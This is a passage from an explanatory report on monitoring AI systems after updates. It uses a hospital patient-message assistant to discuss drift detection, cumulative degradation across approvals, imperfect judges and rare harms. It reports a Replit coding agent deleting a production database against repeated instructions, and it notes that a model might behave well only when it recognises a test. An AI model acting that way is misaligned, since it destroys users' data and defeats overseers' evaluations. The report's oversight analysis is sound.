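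At 75% harmful training, the test found no drift with reasoning on, and Kaplan could say that any real change was probably no larger than three points in either direction. But the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often with reasoning off. Only 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid about four-fifths of the drift. A "no change" result therefore applies only to the settings the tester used. If the hospital validated its assistant with reasoning on and later shortened the reasoning to save money, it could expose a problem that was already in the model.

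An average over many tendencies can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of question, the overall share of aligned answers fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share on self-interest questions fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan tested only two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so the study does not show how often developers' updates cause such changes. The questions also look like test questions, so the method could miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The procedure would still be useful to any auditor, because running an unchanged model twice costs little and shows how much of an apparent change is noise.

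### Small losses that add up

After several updates, the hospital has to decide which version to use as its baseline. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this question in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, when the FDA was first considering letting manufacturers update medical software under a plan approved in advance. Drug researchers already used the term "bio-creep" for small losses that add up over a series of approvals.

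Feng and colleagues simulated software that diagnoses a disease and judged it by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lost no more than five percentage points on either. They then simulated a manufacturer whose updates each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the measures switching each time. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but after every two updates the software was worse on both measures.

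In a second simulation, the updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the software's average sensitivity at the end of each simulation:

| What an update had to match | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first approved version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
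| Every approved version so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When each update was compared with the current version, the software lost about seven points of sensitivity during the steady decline. Comparing updates with the original version prevented this, but in the other simulation it allowed later improvements to be lost, because an update could be much worse than the current version and still match the original.

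One remedy requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving period, because a manufacturer that submits enough updates will eventually get a bad one approved by luck. This stricter rule approves good updates more slowly. In a simulation with rapid improvements, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under it, compared with 77.1% under the rule that used only the latest version.

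The remedy failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing over time, as it might if different kinds of patients arrived each season. Bad updates then sometimes looked better than the current version, and the software ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% if nobody had updated it. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule. This would combine scheduled audits with continual checks, and experts would use the audits to find out whether the automatic rule's assumptions still hold.

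These are simulations of simple diagnostic software, but the hospital could use the same rule and require a new version to come within the agreed margin of the best earlier result, not just the latest one. It would keep the drafts that each approved version wrote for the hospital's 250 old messages, because the developer may retire a version before the hospital needs it for comparison.

### Missing answers and imperfect judges

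All these methods depend on knowing which cases were failures, and often nobody does. If a draft tells a patient that her cough can wait, the hospital may learn weeks later that she had pneumonia, or never learn it if she goes to another hospital. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer whose makers had to wait up to 30 months for a diagnosis to check the result against.

The hospital can use a substitute such as the number of corrections nurses make. But a fall in corrections could mean that the drafts have improved or that busy nurses have stopped reading them carefully. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) proposes combining such easily collected signals with a few expert judgements. Its software estimates a model's current accuracy and calculates when it is worth paying an expert to check more cases. The hospital could do this informally by having clinicians judge extra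 drafts in any week when the pattern of corrections changes.

A second language model can judge every draft, but it will make mistakes. Kaplan argues that these mistakes largely cancel out when the same judge scores a model before and after a change. That is true of a constant bias, but the mistakes still make a real change harder to detect. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the bad drafts and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. If the true failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the share of flagged drafts rises only from 2.8% to 3.6%. Detecting that difference takes about 7,900 drafts in each period, compared with 2,300 for a judge that makes no mistakes. The judge can easily score that many, but the hospital needs almost a month to receive them.

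The same judge would be more useful for finding individual failures. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a dangerous error. At 9,000 drafts a month, that is about one error a month. The judge would catch most of these errors and wrongly flag about 180 drafts a month. Clinicians could read the flagged drafts in about seven hours, compared with 360 hours for all 9,000.

Privacy limits monitoring because the hospital's logs are medical records, and the developer that could repair the model may have no right to see them. Rao and colleagues report that participants in their workshops wanted to know how to review logs without invading users' privacy. The hospital could send the developer a summary without personal details, but the removed details, such as a rare illness or an unusual combination of drugs, may have caused the failure.

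### Rare harms and new kinds of harm

The hospital should not wait for a statistically significant rise in the most serious harms before it acts. One draft that recommends a fatal dose is a good reason to stop using the assistant until someone has found the cause. Besides a method for detecting trends, the hospital needs a way for nurses to report a single case immediately. If a nurse catches the error, the hospital learns about the problem before anyone is harmed, whereas in a product without human review, the first evidence may be an injured user.

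Developers can try to estimate rare risks from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that estimates how likely each test question is to produce a particular harmful answer, then projects the highest of these probabilities among a much larger number of questions. When researchers used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Forecasts this accurate could help a developer distinguish a danger it should expect every day from one expected once in several years, but they would not show whether an update had doubled the risk. The forecasts can also depend on which test questions the researchers chose.

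Monitoring is also limited because people count only the failures they have thought of. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a start-up's production database after repeated instructions not to change anything. *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior*, an essay from Transluce, uses this case to show that AI systems often behave in ways their developers did not foresee. It argues that measuring known behaviour well is not enough, because new models often behave in new ways. It calls for software that looks for unfamiliar behaviour and alerts people to it, and for open test records in which outsiders can notice what the original testers missed.

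The hospital could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose some lonely patients begin writing to the portal every day because the replies are kind, and put off seeing a doctor. Each draft might be accurate and polite, and so pass the clinicians' checklist. A larger sample would measure the items on the checklist more precisely but still miss this pattern. Someone might notice it by reading several weeks of one patient's messages in order, without a checklist, or by asking the nurses what has surprised them lately. Neither method produces a failure rate, but either could lead the hospital to add a new item to the checklist.

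### What practitioners find hard

Monitoring is also difficult for reasons that aren't statistical. In 2025, Rao and colleagues held three workshops with more than 250 participants from government, universities and industry, and reviewed 87 papers. Their report records the difficulties people face without measuring how common each one is, but many of them affect basic steps of the loop.

Logs are often incomplete because parts of a system run on different companies' computers. Employees may also use AI through personal accounts, which their employer cannot monitor. Companies define success differently for each product, which makes it hard to build shared monitoring tools. Some participants asked whether anyone had set a performance baseline. Without one, a team can collect months of data and still not know whether the product has become worse.

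Asking users does not fill the gap. Participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Interaction between people and AI systems also came up more among participants than in the published papers, while security was more common in the papers. Researchers may therefore be neglecting some of the problems practitioners face most often.

Money and staff are further obstacles. One participant said companies have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up when a product gains users quickly, and an organisation without AI experts may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident. Participants also did not know who should fix the problems that monitoring finds, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

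Participants disagreed about how often to check, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The right frequency depends on what the hospital is checking. Software can compare the assistant's settings with the approved ones every hour, because a single mismatch is enough to act on. Checking the failure rate every hour would achieve little if clinicians judged only 100 drafts a week. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in less than eight weeks would require judging more drafts or accepting more false alarms.
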